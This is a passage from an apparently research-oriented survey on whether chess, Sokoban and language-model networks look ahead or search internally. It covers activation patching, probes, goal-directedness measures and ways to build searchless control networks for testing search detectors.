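The average was 7.05%, or about 13 shared features out of 100. It fell to 1.63%, or about three shared features, in positions where the network was confident. Two random lists would overlap by 0.17%.

Each move's features also affected each other much more than they affected the other move's features. In high-confidence positions, removing an earlier feature changed later features for the same move by 67.1% on average and later features for the other move by 1.8%. Lin and colleagues call this parallel reasoning.

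Separate computations could come from a search, which has to follow each line on its own, or from a large collection of heuristics, each supporting its own move. The network's design also encourages separation, because it scores each move only from the squares where the piece starts and lands. Comparing the lines would require combining information from the two computations, and the low measured influence between them gives no sign that this happens before the output. The replacement layers reproduce the original network imperfectly, so they might miss a connection that exists.

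### Solutions that the last layers discard

p.b.'s test assumes that a network which has found a winning line will show it in its outputs. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, give a reason to doubt this. They studied the same Leela network as Jenner's team and read a move from it after every layer, by switching off the contributions of all later layers. In some puzzles the correct move came out on top in a middle layer and then lost its place. The researchers call these forgotten puzzles, and the figures here come from the 2026 revision of their paper.

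Using nearly the same filter as Jenner's team, they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved. They kept a forgotten puzzle only if the network gave each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% once the earlier moves had been played. About 87% of the forgotten puzzles involved a sacrifice. In 68%, the network's final choice was a quiet move, one that neither gives check nor captures.

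A middle layer might produce the right move without looking ahead. The moves read after layer 10 earned a rating of only 1082 in the researchers' tournament, against 2268 for the full network, and early layers tend to favor captures. Since 78% of the correct moves were captures and 77% were checks, a simple bias toward such moves would get many of them right.

Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the look-ahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles. The landing square of the third move again had an unusually large effect, and a probe identified that square in up to 79% of cases, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. Cutting the L12H12 weight again lowered the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. In puzzles where patching had shown look-ahead and the right move still ranked first just before the last layer, cutting this weight made the move lose first place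 29.9% of the time. Look-ahead therefore helped produce some of the right moves that the network later discarded, although the others may depend more on simpler heuristics.

Most of the change happens very late. In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles the right move was still on top after the last attention layer and lost its place only in the feed-forward layer that follows. To find out why, the researchers measured which chess concepts each layer's moves favour. For a concept such as king safety, with value c(s) in position s and c(s_m) after move m, a layer that gives move m the probability π(m) has the preference

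Δc = Σ_m π(m) · [c(s_m) − c(s)]

For example, suppose a layer gives 70% probability to a move that improves king safety by 10 points and 30% to one that reduces it by 40. Its preference is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 40 = −5, so on average its moves make the king less safe. In the real network, the early and middle layers favoured attack and the late layers gave more weight to safety.

The researchers then pushed the activations h in the opposite direction. With g for the average direction in which a preference increases, they used

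h′ = h + α · (average length of h) · g / (length of g)

and a negative α reduces the preference. The best results came from making the network care less about the opponent's threats, in the second-to-last layer and with α = −0.5. This recovered 71.7% of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles, which had played no part in choosing the setting. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles it solved 519 more and lost 129 that the network had solved before. Random directions helped much less.

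The experiment is good evidence that a preference for safe play suppresses correct sacrifices, but weaker evidence that the network had found those sacrifices by looking ahead. Puzzles contain many more winning sacrifices than ordinary games do, so a general push towards aggression should help whether or not the network has looked ahead. With the same push, the network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in the general set that no layer had solved before. The case for look-ahead in forgotten puzzles therefore depends on the patching and attention experiments.

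Leela's policy learns from tree search, but the search does not make the network's mistake of preferring the quiet move in the forgotten puzzles. When the researchers ran the training search on these puzzles, it gave the correct move 93.1% of its visits on average. The network probably learned a preference for safety that is sensible in ordinary games and applies it where it does not fit.

This somewhat weakens p.b.'s argument. A network that misses a mate may have computed the line and then chosen a safer move, so a wrong move doesn't show that the network failed to look ahead. This may not apply to the winning estimates, because Sandmann and colleagues studied discarded moves and did not test whether the network also discards its conclusions about the result.

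### How general the procedure is

The reused attention heads suggest a somewhat general procedure, but an example from Lin and colleagues shows that the computation can be unreliable. In one position, White can checkmate immediately by taking a pawn on h7 with the queen. A program that tried every legal move and checked for mate would always find this move, but BT4 gave it a probability of 28.8% and preferred a different capture, at 35.8%.

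Part of the network's computation fit the position. The queen needs the support of a white bishop on d3, and the researchers found features on h7 that represent the bishop's influence on that square. When they made the network treat h7 as defended by a black rook, the probability of the mating move correctly fell to 9.3%.

But when they removed White's own g2 pawn, which has nothing to do with the mate, the probability rose to 91.7%. Disabling the feature that detects the pawn had almost the same effect. They traced the lower original probability to defence features, which made the network treat the queen as safely protected and favour a calmer move. Such failures are rare, since BT4 solves 99.6% of mates in one, but they indicate that it finds mates by combining clues about attack and defence, because an exhaustive check of the legal moves would not depend on the g2 pawn.

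If stronger play came from a general procedure that follows lines of play further, one might expect more skill to matter most in longer tactics. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) provides some indirect evidence on this. Litman studied Maia-3, a searchless network that imitates human players and takes a rating as an input, so a researcher can raise its skill without changing any parameters. For each move, Litman removed the attention heads one at a time and calculated their average layer, weighting each head by how much its removal changed the move's score.

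Raising the rating from 700 to 2500 moved this average deeper by 0.52 to 0.88 of a layer for forks, moves that attack two pieces at once. But the average also moved deeper for quiet moves and blunders. It moved further for mates than for the best other move in the same position, by 0.15 of a layer for mates in one, 0.10 for mates in two and 0.12 for mates in three, with overlapping margins of error. This extra shift doesn't grow with the length of the mate, so it can't be taken as a measure of look-ahead. A network might still calculate further without moving the work to deeper layers.

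A direct test would use positions whose solutions the network could not have learned as patterns. p.b.'s proposal to withhold one tactical motif from part of the training would do this, and Cruz suggests using positions absent from the training data or chess with slightly altered rules. None of the studies described here ran such a test. They found components that work across many positions, which a lookup table would not have, but they don't show how well those components would generalize to new kinds of position.

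### Short of search, but no longer a known negative

The experiments on Leela provide little evidence about whether it compares the opponent's possible replies, as minimax does when it takes the minimum. Jenner's team kept only puzzles in which the weak network already gave the opponent's reply a high probability, so the puzzles contain almost no test of this. Patching the square where the reply lands also had little effect of its own, even when that square differed from the first move's.

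Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may have been too obvious to need much computation, or that destroying the opponent's best reply may leave White's first move looking just as good. Cruz found that probes could read the opponent's moves quite accurately, but patching showed no important direct role for them. A network could therefore represent the expected reply without comparing it with alternatives, or it could compare replies when several are plausible, which these experiments were not designed to detect.

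This evidence doesn't justify labeling Leela's network as either a searcher or a non-searcher. The network can't serve as a negative control for look-ahead, and we don't know whether it can serve as one for comparison of alternatives.

A wrong label does harm when developers adjust a detector to remove false alarms. If they adjust it so that it no longer responds to Leela's use of future moves, it may miss networks that search, because those also have to use information about future moves.

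Developers also can't ensure the label is correct by choosing positions in which Leela plays badly, because the forgotten puzzles show that it can look ahead and still choose the wrong move. Leela might not look ahead in ordinary quiet positions, but developers would have to demonstrate that, and the available experiments cover mainly tactical puzzles.

### The network distilled from Stockfish

Nearly all of this evidence concerns Leela, whose policy learned from the visit counts of a tree search. None of these studies ran its look-ahead experiments on the transformer that Ruoss and colleagues trained on Stockfish's scores. Jenner and colleagues conjecture that this transformer may also have learned to look ahead or search, since it resembles their Leela network in architecture and strength. Sandmann and colleagues conjecture that a conflict between learned algorithms and learned preferences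 may also occur in it.

The training gives some reason to expect look-ahead. Stockfish's scores depend on what happens later in the line, as Leela's visit counts do, so a network that computes likely future moves could predict either of them better. But a network that has learned enough patterns could also predict them better, and similar strength doesn't imply a similar mechanism. The experiment would also have to change, because the main version of the distilled network estimates the chance of winning for one candidate move at a time and doesn't give probabilities for moves. In the knight puzzle, a researcher would give it the move to g6, alter the board at h6, and test whether information about the rook's move to h4 affects the estimate. The researcher would first have to find where the network stores information about each square, because the methods used on Leela rely on its separate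 activations for all 64 squares.

A positive result would also mean something slightly different, because an outside program compares the candidate moves and no single pass has to choose between them. Within a pass, the network could still compare Black's possible replies or White's later moves. Evidence that it follows one line of play would establish look-ahead, and evidence that it compares several replies would establish internal search. Until someone runs these tests, the distilled network can't serve as a known negative for either.

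## What each kind of detector would report on a searchless network

Some detectors would give the same result on the distilled Stockfish network whether or not it searches internally. Others would respond to things that often accompany search, such as information about later moves. The experiments behind these methods mostly used gridworlds, puzzle games and language models, so we have to infer their results on a distilled chess network from how each method works.

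### Scores computed from behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we may ascribe goals to a system when doing so helps us predict what it does. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a numerical measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). Given a utility function U, which assigns values to outcomes, MEG measures how well we can predict a system's decisions by assuming it is optimizing U.

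Clumsy systems can have goals too, so perfect play would be too strict a model. For every average utility that some policy could achieve, MacDermott and colleagues therefore take the most random policy that achieves it. This gives a family of policies Π_U that includes both pure chance and perfect play. MEG is the predictive success of the best-fitting member, minus that of random guessing:

MEG_U(π) = max_{π′ ∈ Π_U} E_π[ Σ_D ( log π′(D | Pa_D) − log(1/|dom(D)|) ) ]

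Here π is the system's actual policy, D a decision, Pa_D the information available when the system makes it, and |dom(D)| the number of options.

In their example, a mouse smells whether some cheese is to its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best-fitting policy does the same, and its average log probability is 0.8·log 0.8 + 0.2·log 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gets log 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. A mouse that always went the other way would score the same, because MEG doesn't distinguish seeking an outcome from avoiding it.

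The formula doesn't refer to how the system reaches its decisions, so two systems with the same policy in the same environment get the same score, even if one searches and the other looks up its moves in a table. The seven programs described earlier, which mix lookup and search in different proportions, play identical moves in a game with ten options per turn. If every position has a single best move, each program scores log 10, or about 2.30, per decision. MEG therefore can't work as a search detector, although MacDermott and colleagues don't offer it as one.

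A distilled network doesn't copy its engine exactly, so their scores could differ, but any difference would come from the moves they choose. MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in a small gridworld where the agent has to reach a goal without falling off a cliff. Measured against the environment's own reward, an optimal policy scored 37.8, while a policy that acted at random a tenth of the time scored only 2.4. The score probably fell so far because the policies in Π_U make serious errors less often than minor ones, whereas random moves are as likely to take the agent off the cliff as on a harmless detour. A chess network that usually plays well but occasionally blunders a piece might score lower for the same reason, and an auditor could mistake its tactical unreliability for a lack of goals.

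Computing MEG exactly for chess is infeasible because the algorithm needs a value for every position that could arise in play. An auditor could use Stockfish's scores instead, but the result would then depend largely on how well the network reproduces the scores it learned from, so a distilled network would get a high MEG almost by construction.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that no such score is objective, because the score depends on how the researcher models the goal and the environment. The paper asks how to distinguish the goal of winning a tennis match from that of winning it within a set time. The distilled Stockfish network raises the same problem, since its training labels gave slow and quick forced mates the same value. It might score well for the goal of winning and worse for the goal of winning quickly.

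Rajcic and Søgaard also object that the model behind MEG leaves out how agents influence each other's decisions. In chess, a researcher can avoid this problem by fixing the opponent's policy and treating it as part of the environment, but the MEG score then depends on the opponent.

MacDermott and colleagues hope to extend MEG to utility functions that take a network's hidden activations as input. Two networks that play identically could then get different scores, so nobody could predict a searchless network's score from its moves alone.

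### Whether the system would adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) instead defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock of the right size can block a pipe perfectly, but it wouldn't adapt to a wider pipe, so it is not an agent.

In the paper's main example, a mouse on ice chooses left or right. It goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. Choosing right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and choosing left gets it with probability 0.30. If the ice changes so that the mouse slips with probability 0.75, these two results swap. A mouse that learns of the change and switches to choosing left counts as an agent.

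For a trained network, the answer depends on whether retraining counts as adapting. Kenton and colleagues use the example of a thermostat whose heater is changed so that it cools the room. The thermostat already on the wall won't adapt, but its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change. They therefore count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent, but not the thermostat alone. Likewise, they count the process that trains a policy by trial and error as an agent, but generally not the frozen policy.

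If the rules of chess changed so that the player who gives checkmate loses, the distilled network would keep giving checkmate, because its input doesn't include the rules and so its estimates wouldn't change. If Ruoss and colleagues relabelled their positions with an engine programmed with the new rule and trained a new network on those labels, that network would learn to avoid giving checkmate. By this criterion, the network together with its training process is an agent, but the frozen network alone is not.

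This negative result for the frozen network is weak evidence about whether it searches, because a system that searches could get the same result. MuZero, for example, searches using a learned model of the game. If the rules changed after training and its input didn't reveal the change, its search would keep predicting results by the old rules. A detector built on this criterion would not flag the distilled network, but it could also miss learned optimizers whose model of the world is fixed in their parameters. If retraining counts, the detector would instead flag nearly every trained network, because different rewards or labels would have produced a different network.

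MacDermott and colleagues also object that the algorithm in *Discovering Agents* needs someone to mark which variables describe how the world works, such as the slipperiness of the ice, and that its result can change if the same model is drawn without these marks. But they see an advantage in testing how a system responds to changes in these variables, because this may distinguish real goals from goals that only fit its behaviour in familiar situations.

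### Reading future moves from activations

A probe can predict a system's future moves even when the system does not represent them. Consider an agent that walks through a grid with four columns and many rows, towards a goal at the top of the last column. It steps right if it is not yet in the last column, and otherwise steps up. It has no memory and considers only the present step. As long as it has at least three moves left, its column determines all three:

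| Present column | Next move | Second move | Third move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | right |
| 2 | right | right | up |
| 3 | right | up | up |
| 4 | up | up | up |

The agent's activations must contain some information about its column, because its rule depends on the column. If they contain the column number, a linear probe can compare it with a threshold and predict every move in the table perfectly. For the third move, the probe only has to check whether the number is below 2. Restricting the test to states with the same present move doesn't prevent this, because among the three columns where the agent steps right, the column still determines the third move.

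The same is true of any deterministic policy in a deterministic world. If π(s) is the move in state s, and T(s, a) is the state that follows after move a, then

s₂ = T(s₁, π(s₁)),  s₃ = T(s₂, π(s₂)),  and the third move is π(s₃)

so the third move is a fixed function of the present state s₁. Whether a simple probe can compute it depends on how complicated this function is. In chess it is very complicated, and the opponent's reply matters too, so a successful probe on a chess network is much better evidence than one on the grid agent. But the network may have made the probe's task easier by computing ordinary features, such as which squares each piece attacks.

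A probe on the raw input is a useful baseline. In the grid it would also get every move right, showing that the agent's activations add nothing. Jenner and colleagues used another baseline, a probe on a random network. Neither accounts for ordinary chess knowledge, so a better baseline is a probe on an equally strong network that doesn't search.

Researchers can also test probes where simple rules fail. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) did this with a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and a single wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Their network is recurrent, meaning it carries internal activations from one step to the next. They trained probes on difficult levels that a greedy player can't solve, and the best probe predicted the direction of box moves 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy.

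They then edited the activations to change what each probe read and counted how often the agent's actions changed to match. The predictive score here is F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and penalizes both misses and false positives.

| What the probe reads | Predictive score | Edits that changed the action to match |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of box moves | 86.4 | 49.3% |
| Direction of the agent's moves | 72.3 | 7.1% |
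| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5% |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6% |

The second and third probes predicted the future fairly well, but editing the information they read rarely changed what the agent did. A detector that used only the predictive score would have counted that information as part of the agent's plan.

### Changing the activations

Interventions are better evidence than probes, but the grid agent could still pass a careless test. If a researcher changes its internal column number from 2 to 4, the probe's prediction changes and the agent steps up instead of right. On the next turn, the agent reads its true column and steps right. A stricter test would make a single edit and check whether it changes moves several steps later. The chess networks discussed here keep no activations between turns, so an edit can affect only the current move.

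A network can pass a test on its present move by using a stored multi-move pattern. The pattern that p.b. described for the knight puzzle depends on h4. If Leela's network had learned that pattern, damaging the activations for h4 would make the knight move less likely, just as it would if the network had worked out the rook's checkmate.

Researchers could learn more by replacing the information than by destroying it. They could overwrite the representation of the rook move with that of another move, using some substitutes that still win and others that don't. If the network works out consequences, it should still prefer the knight move when the substitute wins, but not when it doesn't. If it relies on a stored pattern, any substitute that breaks the pattern should weaken that preference by about the same amount, whether or not it wins. The substitutes would have to create combinations absent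 from training, because the network might otherwise have a stored pattern for each.

This experiment would test for look-ahead along one line. To test for search, researchers would also need to find where the network stores the value of each line, raise the value of a line it had rejected, and see whether it switches to that line.

Taufeeque and colleagues looked for stored values of this kind in their Sokoban agent. They found a plan (a sequence of future actions) that influenced the agent's behavior and that the agent sometimes revised. But they found no sign that the agent held several plans at once or assigned a value to each, and they concluded, with low confidence, that it does not search.

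*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a later study of a Sokoban network, examined how the plans form. The network extends paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the goals. A negative value can also travel back along a path and remove its last few steps, which lets an alternative emerge. The researchers call this a form of backtracking. Such a network is a good positive control for plan representation, but whether to label it as searching depends on whether trying alternatives one after another counts as search.

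### Planning and improvising in language models

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, combine reading and intervention in one test. Suppose a language model is about to write token y_n and will later write token y_m. They use sparse autoencoders to look for a feature that already promotes y_m, then suppress that feature and let the model continue. They call this planning if y_n changes, at least one token between y_n and y_m changes, and y_m disappears from the output. They call it improvisation if features that promote y_m influence the output only just before the model writes y_m.

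Nainani and colleagues tried the test on a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". Earlier work had found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from Anthropic, represented "rabbit" and "habit" as candidate rhymes before it began the second line. Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, also produced a valid rhyme, "habit", but they found no feature in it that met both criteria. The test can therefore come out negative on a model that completes the task competently. This result doesn't measure how often the test is right, because a negative control needs a label that doesn't come from the detector, and nobody knew beforehand whether Gemma was improvising.

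The researchers also examined 60 short programming tasks that an instruction-tuned version of Gemma solved. They classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation, and gave the other 36 neither label. One planning task was to sort pairs by their second element, which requires an extra instruction in Python containing the number 1. Just before the model wrote the comma that introduces this instruction, a feature already promoted the 1. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its test.

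A stored pattern could also produce this result. Sorting by the second element is a common idiom in Python, and a model that had memorized the whole phrase might treat the comma and the 1 as parts of one unit. This could still count as planning under Nainani and colleagues' definition, which requires only that one future target influence the steps towards it, but it would be a false alarm for a search detector.

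Suppressing a feature can also damage the model's output in general. In some cases the model wrote nonsense after the intervention, so the later token disappeared too. The researchers labelled these cases "can't say", along with cases where the later token already appeared in the prompt. Without these exclusions, a fully automatic detector would count some of these cases as planning.

The planning label may also be related to difficulty. Gemma without instruction tuning solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. On one task it failed, its features promoted both the right continuation and a wrong one, and suppressing the wrong one made it produce the correct formula. This comes closer than the other examples to evidence about alternatives, but it doesn't show that the model evaluated the two continuations before choosing.

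The test would need changes to work on a chess policy network, which outputs one move per forward pass and gets a new position before the next. Without a continuation to compare, researchers could measure only how suppressing a feature affects the current move. This measurement is much the same as activation patching and has the same problem with stored patterns.

### Giving the network more time

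An engine plays better when it has more time to search, so one could look for the same improvement in a network. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) wondered whether a network that imitates a planner almost perfectly should count as planning. They chose to measure planning by behaviour, and expected a planner to handle new situations, learn from relatively little data, and improve with more time to think.

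Guez and colleagues built the type of recurrent Sokoban network that Taufeeque and colleagues later studied. The main version has three layers and runs through them three times before every action. After training, they made it wait for up to ten steps at the start of each level. The puzzle didn't change during the wait, but the network kept computing, and its success on medium-difficulty levels rose by about 5%.

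A simpler recurrent network did not improve with extra time, but it is a poor control for skill. A larger network of that type solved only 74% of standard levels, while the main network solved 99%. We can't tell from this comparison whether an equally strong network that doesn't plan would also benefit from extra time.

Taufeeque and colleagues found a gain of 4.7% from six extra steps and a slight decline beyond sixteen. The gain was largest on levels with long solutions. The agent solved some levels only when given the extra steps. Without them, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early on those levels. Their probes showed that the plan became longer and more accurate during the extra steps.

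The agent also took extra time without being told to, sometimes walking in a circle before touching a box even though every step reduced its reward. Making it wait for six steps at the start eliminated about 75% of the early circles. In a version that penalized waiting less than moving, the agent replaced many of its circles with waiting.

These results show that the network keeps refining its answer, but not that it compares plans. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Thomas Bush and colleagues start from such results and ask whether the agent plans or only appears to because of complex learned heuristics. A heuristic could need several rounds of computation to combine information from distant parts of the board. Taufeeque and colleagues also found that the extra time a level required was unrelated to the number of states that A*, a standard search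 algorithm, expanded to solve it.

A fixed-depth chess network can't be tested by giving it extra time. Leela's network always uses 15 layers, and it gives the same answer if it receives the same input twice, because it carries nothing over. Training a deeper network is not an equivalent test, because the deeper network learns different parameters and may store different knowledge. An auditor should therefore record the test as inapplicable, not negative. Taufeeque and colleagues report that a fixed-depth Sokoban network also had a plan representation that influenced its actions, so a network can represent a plan even if it can't use extra time.

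### Changing the goal

A search procedure that keeps its objective separate can adapt as soon as the objective changes. In the small tree at the start, White chose between A, worth min(3, 6), and B, worth min(2, ?). In a helpmate, where Black cooperates, the program would use a maximum for Black as well:

max( max(3, 6), max(2, ?) )

Move A is now worth 6 instead of 3, and the program can no longer skip the fourth position, because that position might be worth even more. The program can handle the new task after one change to its code, without any new examples.

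Nobody knows how to make the same change inside Leela's network, so p.b. suggested retraining it on helpmates instead, but expected the result to be difficult to interpret. Fast learning would not settle the dispute, because Jenner also expects the network to learn quickly, mainly by using knowledge that is closer to patterns than to search. Slow learning wouldn't settle it either, because an internal search could have the assumption of a hostile opponent built into many of its parameters.

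The experiment would be more informative with a second network that plays ordinary chess equally well and is known not to search. Researchers would train both networks on the same helpmates and compare how many examples each needed. They could also train both on short helpmates and test them on longer ones. A procedure for following lines of play might still work on the longer ones, at least within the limits of the network's depth, while patterns learned from short ones should help less.

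Taufeeque and colleagues provide a partial precedent for testing on larger problems. They replaced the part of their Sokoban network that accepts only 10 × 10 grids with a readout based on probes, and did not retrain the recurrent layers. The network then solved only 64 of 484 levels that were larger in both dimensions. This shows that part of its method works on levels larger than those it was trained on, although the goal of the game stayed the same.

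For the distilled Stockfish network, researchers would also have to decide where to change the goal. If the outside program picked the move with the lowest estimate instead of the highest, the player would immediately start making bad moves, without retraining. Researchers who tested the whole player might conclude that it has a replaceable objective and adapts at once. But only the outside program would have changed, and the network would compute the same estimates as before.

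## How to build a control that is known not to search

Several of the tests above need a second network that plays as well as the first and is known not to search. To know that it doesn't search, a developer needs a reason, based on how the network was built, why its forward pass never generates and compares options. The best reasons apply only to very small games or very weak players.

### Lookup tables

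A network that stores an answer for every position has no need to consider later ones. Suppose a program has solved a small game. A developer can give a network one unit for each position, which responds to that position and no other, and connect the unit to the best move. Garrido Merchán (2026), in *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games*, gives a formula for such a unit. If n binary inputs describe the board, s is the stored position, x the current position and z the number of zeros in s, the unit computes

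ReLU( x · (2s − 1) + z − (n − 1) )

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The result is 1 if x equals s and 0 otherwise. For s = (1, 0, 1), the input (1, 0, 1) gives 2 + 1 − 2 = 1, while (1, 1, 1) gives 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. The solver searched, but it finished before the network played its first move.

One of the games in the paper is Connect Four on a board with four columns and five rows, where three in a row wins. It has 104,399 unfinished positions. With 40 inputs for the two players' pieces and four possible moves, a full table needs 104,399 × (40 + 1 + 4), or about 4.7 million parameters. The table would play perfectly with fewer parameters than the smallest of Ruoss and colleagues' three main chess networks.

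Garrido Merchán had a language model write the parameters of such networks directly, without training. The network for this board has only 62,363 parameters, because general rules handle most positions and stored rows correct the other 751. It gets the best possible result from every position. But the rules score all candidate moves side by side, partly by what each move leads to. A similar network, for the chess endgame of king and queen against king, counts the moves the opponent would have after each candidate. Comparing moves by the positions they lead to is a search one move deep, even inside a single forward pass, although Garrido Merchán describes these networks as doing no search. A strict negative control should use the full table instead.

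Full tables are impossible for larger games such as standard Connect Four, which has about 10^13 positions. In that game, the rules alone won over 99% of games against a random player but lost all 800 games against a program that searched four moves ahead. In the endgame of king and rook against king, the rules found 84.9% of mates in one but won only 0.57% of 3,000 complete games.

A lookup table also looks nothing like a trained network, so a detector might fail to flag it merely because it is unfamiliar. *Tracr* (2023) describes a compiler that turns readable programs into transformer parameters, but acknowledges that the resulting models have limited realism. As a compromise, *InterpBench* (2024) provides 86 transformers trained to carry out known algorithms. During training, the researchers swap corresponding intermediate values in the transformer and in a reference program, and adjust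 the transformer so that its output matches the program's. They also train the parts of the transformer that have no counterpart in the program. Methods for finding circuits behaved similarly on these networks and on naturally trained ones. A developer could use this method to train a transformer to follow a lookup program, but would then have to check that it does.

Ordinary training on a solved game doesn't guarantee that the network won't search. The developer can check its move in every position, but can't tell from correct moves how the network chose them. If the network has too few parameters to store each answer separately, it has to exploit regularities in the game, and it might do so by calculating a few moves ahead.

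### Few layers, but many lines at once

A layer can use only the results of earlier layers. Working out a move, then the resulting position, then the reply takes several steps in sequence, so a network with two layers seems unable to look far ahead.

Width weakens this argument. A fixed sequence of moves changes the board in a known way, so whether it wins depends only on the current board. On the small Connect Four board, a few units could test whether playing column 2, then column 3 for the opponent, then column 2 again makes three in a row. There are only 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 such sequences, and one group of units can test them all in parallel. The next layers only have to check whether some first move leaves a winning answer to every reply. This is a search three moves deep, and longer sequences would require hardly any more layers.

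The number of possible move sequences grows quickly with their length. *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (Ye, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives an average of about 31 legal moves per chess position, which makes about 30,000 sequences of three moves and 29 million of five. A small network can't test all of the longer sequences separately, but it could test a few that often matter. A shallow control therefore has a rough upper limit on how much it can search, which depends on its width as well as its depth.

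Making a network shallow can reduce its skill only slightly if it would be weak at any depth. Ye and colleagues trained transformers on 100,000 games to predict Stockfish's best move. A one-layer network predicted it correctly in 29.6% of test positions, compared with 35.4% for two layers, 36.9% for four and 35.0% for sixteen. Depth matters more with more data, as in the depth experiment by Ruoss and colleagues.

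### Naming the move directly

A behaviour-cloned policy chooses a move without a program that tries every legal move and compares the scores. In Ruoss and colleagues' experiments on a million games, the cloned network solved 65.7% of puzzles, compared with 83.3% for the network that scored every move.

Choosing a move in one pass guarantees only that nothing outside the network compares moves. Leela's policy network also chooses a move in one pass, and it looks ahead. Cloning, which trains a network to predict a player's moves, is still useful for making controls of different strengths. Monroe and colleagues trained versions of Maia-3 with 5, 23 and 79 million parameters on human games, and these predicted the human player's move 55.4%, 56.6% and 57.1% of the time. A developer could use Maia-3's rating input to match the strength of another network. It would remain uncertain whether these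 controls search, since people also calculate and a network might learn to do so in order to predict them.

### Removing look-ahead from a strong network

A developer could instead start with Leela's network and disable the attention heads that carry information about future moves. They would then repeat the patching experiments to see whether the landing square of the third move still affects the first move. Finally, they would measure the remaining skill in both games and puzzles, because results on the two diverged in the experiments by Miłosz and colleagues.

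Disabling attention heads removes only the look-ahead that somebody has found, and L12H12 is not the only route. If the damaged network still plays well, it may never have needed look-ahead in those positions, or another route may have taken over. If it plays badly, the disabled heads may also have been doing work unrelated to look-ahead, such as tracking which squares a rook attacks. Disabling an equal number of other heads would show how much skill the network loses from any damage of that size. Training the network further could restore its strength, but might also rebuild the look-ahead.

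### Two networks from one teacher

Developers can also train two networks on the same teacher's moves so that they differ mainly in whether they produce future positions. Ye and colleagues did something close to this with two transformers, each with 8 layers and about 7 million parameters, trained on moves chosen by Stockfish 16. One receives a position and outputs a move. The other, called DiffuSearch, must also produce the position after that move, the opponent's reply, and so on, up to four moves with three positions in between.

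DiffuSearch chooses a move by a method called discrete diffusion. It starts with blanks for the move and for everything after it. The network predicts all of them, an outside program keeps the most confident predictions and blanks the rest, and the network predicts again. This happens 20 times, so the move can depend on a future position that the network has already filled in.

| Network | Training games | Rating | Puzzles solved | Moves that match Stockfish's |
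|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct move | 10,000 | 1075 | 4.0% | 22.1% |
| DiffuSearch | 10,000 | 1728 | 39.5% | 41.3% |
| Direct move | 100,000 | 1467 | 20.8% | 36.6% |
| DiffuSearch | 100,000 | 1995 | 58.5% | 48.7% |

DiffuSearch even did better than the direct network combined with a tree search of 100 simulations. That combination was rated 1186 after 10,000 training games and 1469 after 100,000. Ye and colleagues conclude that DiffuSearch searches implicitly. This makes it a natural candidate for the positive partner in a pair, but some of their other results make that label doubtful.

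An ablation of DiffuSearch used 10,000 games to train versions of the network on less accurate future moves and positions. With random moves and random positions, the network matched Stockfish's move 22.7% of the time, hardly better than the direct network. With random moves after the first but the correct resulting positions, it reached 39.5%. Stockfish's continuations raised this only to 41.3%. About 90% of the gain over random futures therefore required no information about how good play would continue. The network may have benefited mainly from learning how moves change the board, which is useful whether or not it looks ahead.

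Another version learned to work with different numbers of future steps. With the same parameters, it matched Stockfish's move 38.1% of the time when it filled in one future step and 34.7% when it filled in none. A network trained without any future steps reached 23.4%, although it also encoded the order of its inputs differently. Much of the benefit seems to come from training with future steps rather than from filling them in during play.

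DiffuSearch's predicted futures were also often wrong. When trained on 10,000 games, it correctly predicted the position after its own move only 37% of the time. With 100,000 games this rose to 99%, and its prediction of the player's next move after the opponent's reply matched Stockfish's choice in 20% of cases, so the version trained on more games is the better candidate. To test whether it uses its predictions, researchers could fix a false future position, let the network fill in the rest, and see whether its first move changes. Even a clear change would show only that the network looks ahead along one line, not that it compares several.

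### What has to be equal within a pair

Both networks should have the same data, size and training. Otherwise, a detector could respond to a difference in any of these, just as it could respond to traces of fine-tuning. The two networks in Ye and colleagues' main comparison differ in more than whether they predict how the game will continue. DiffuSearch has up to seven items to learn from each position, while the direct network has one. It also runs 20 passes per move instead of one and lets information flow in both directions along its sequence.

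Two of their other networks are closer comparisons for DiffuSearch. One is a version of DiffuSearch trained by the same method but without future steps. The other learned the same futures as DiffuSearch but writes them from left to right, starting with the move, so the futures it writes can't influence that move. Its move matched Stockfish's 27.4% of the time. Neither network is known not to search internally, but each removes some of the other differences from DiffuSearch.

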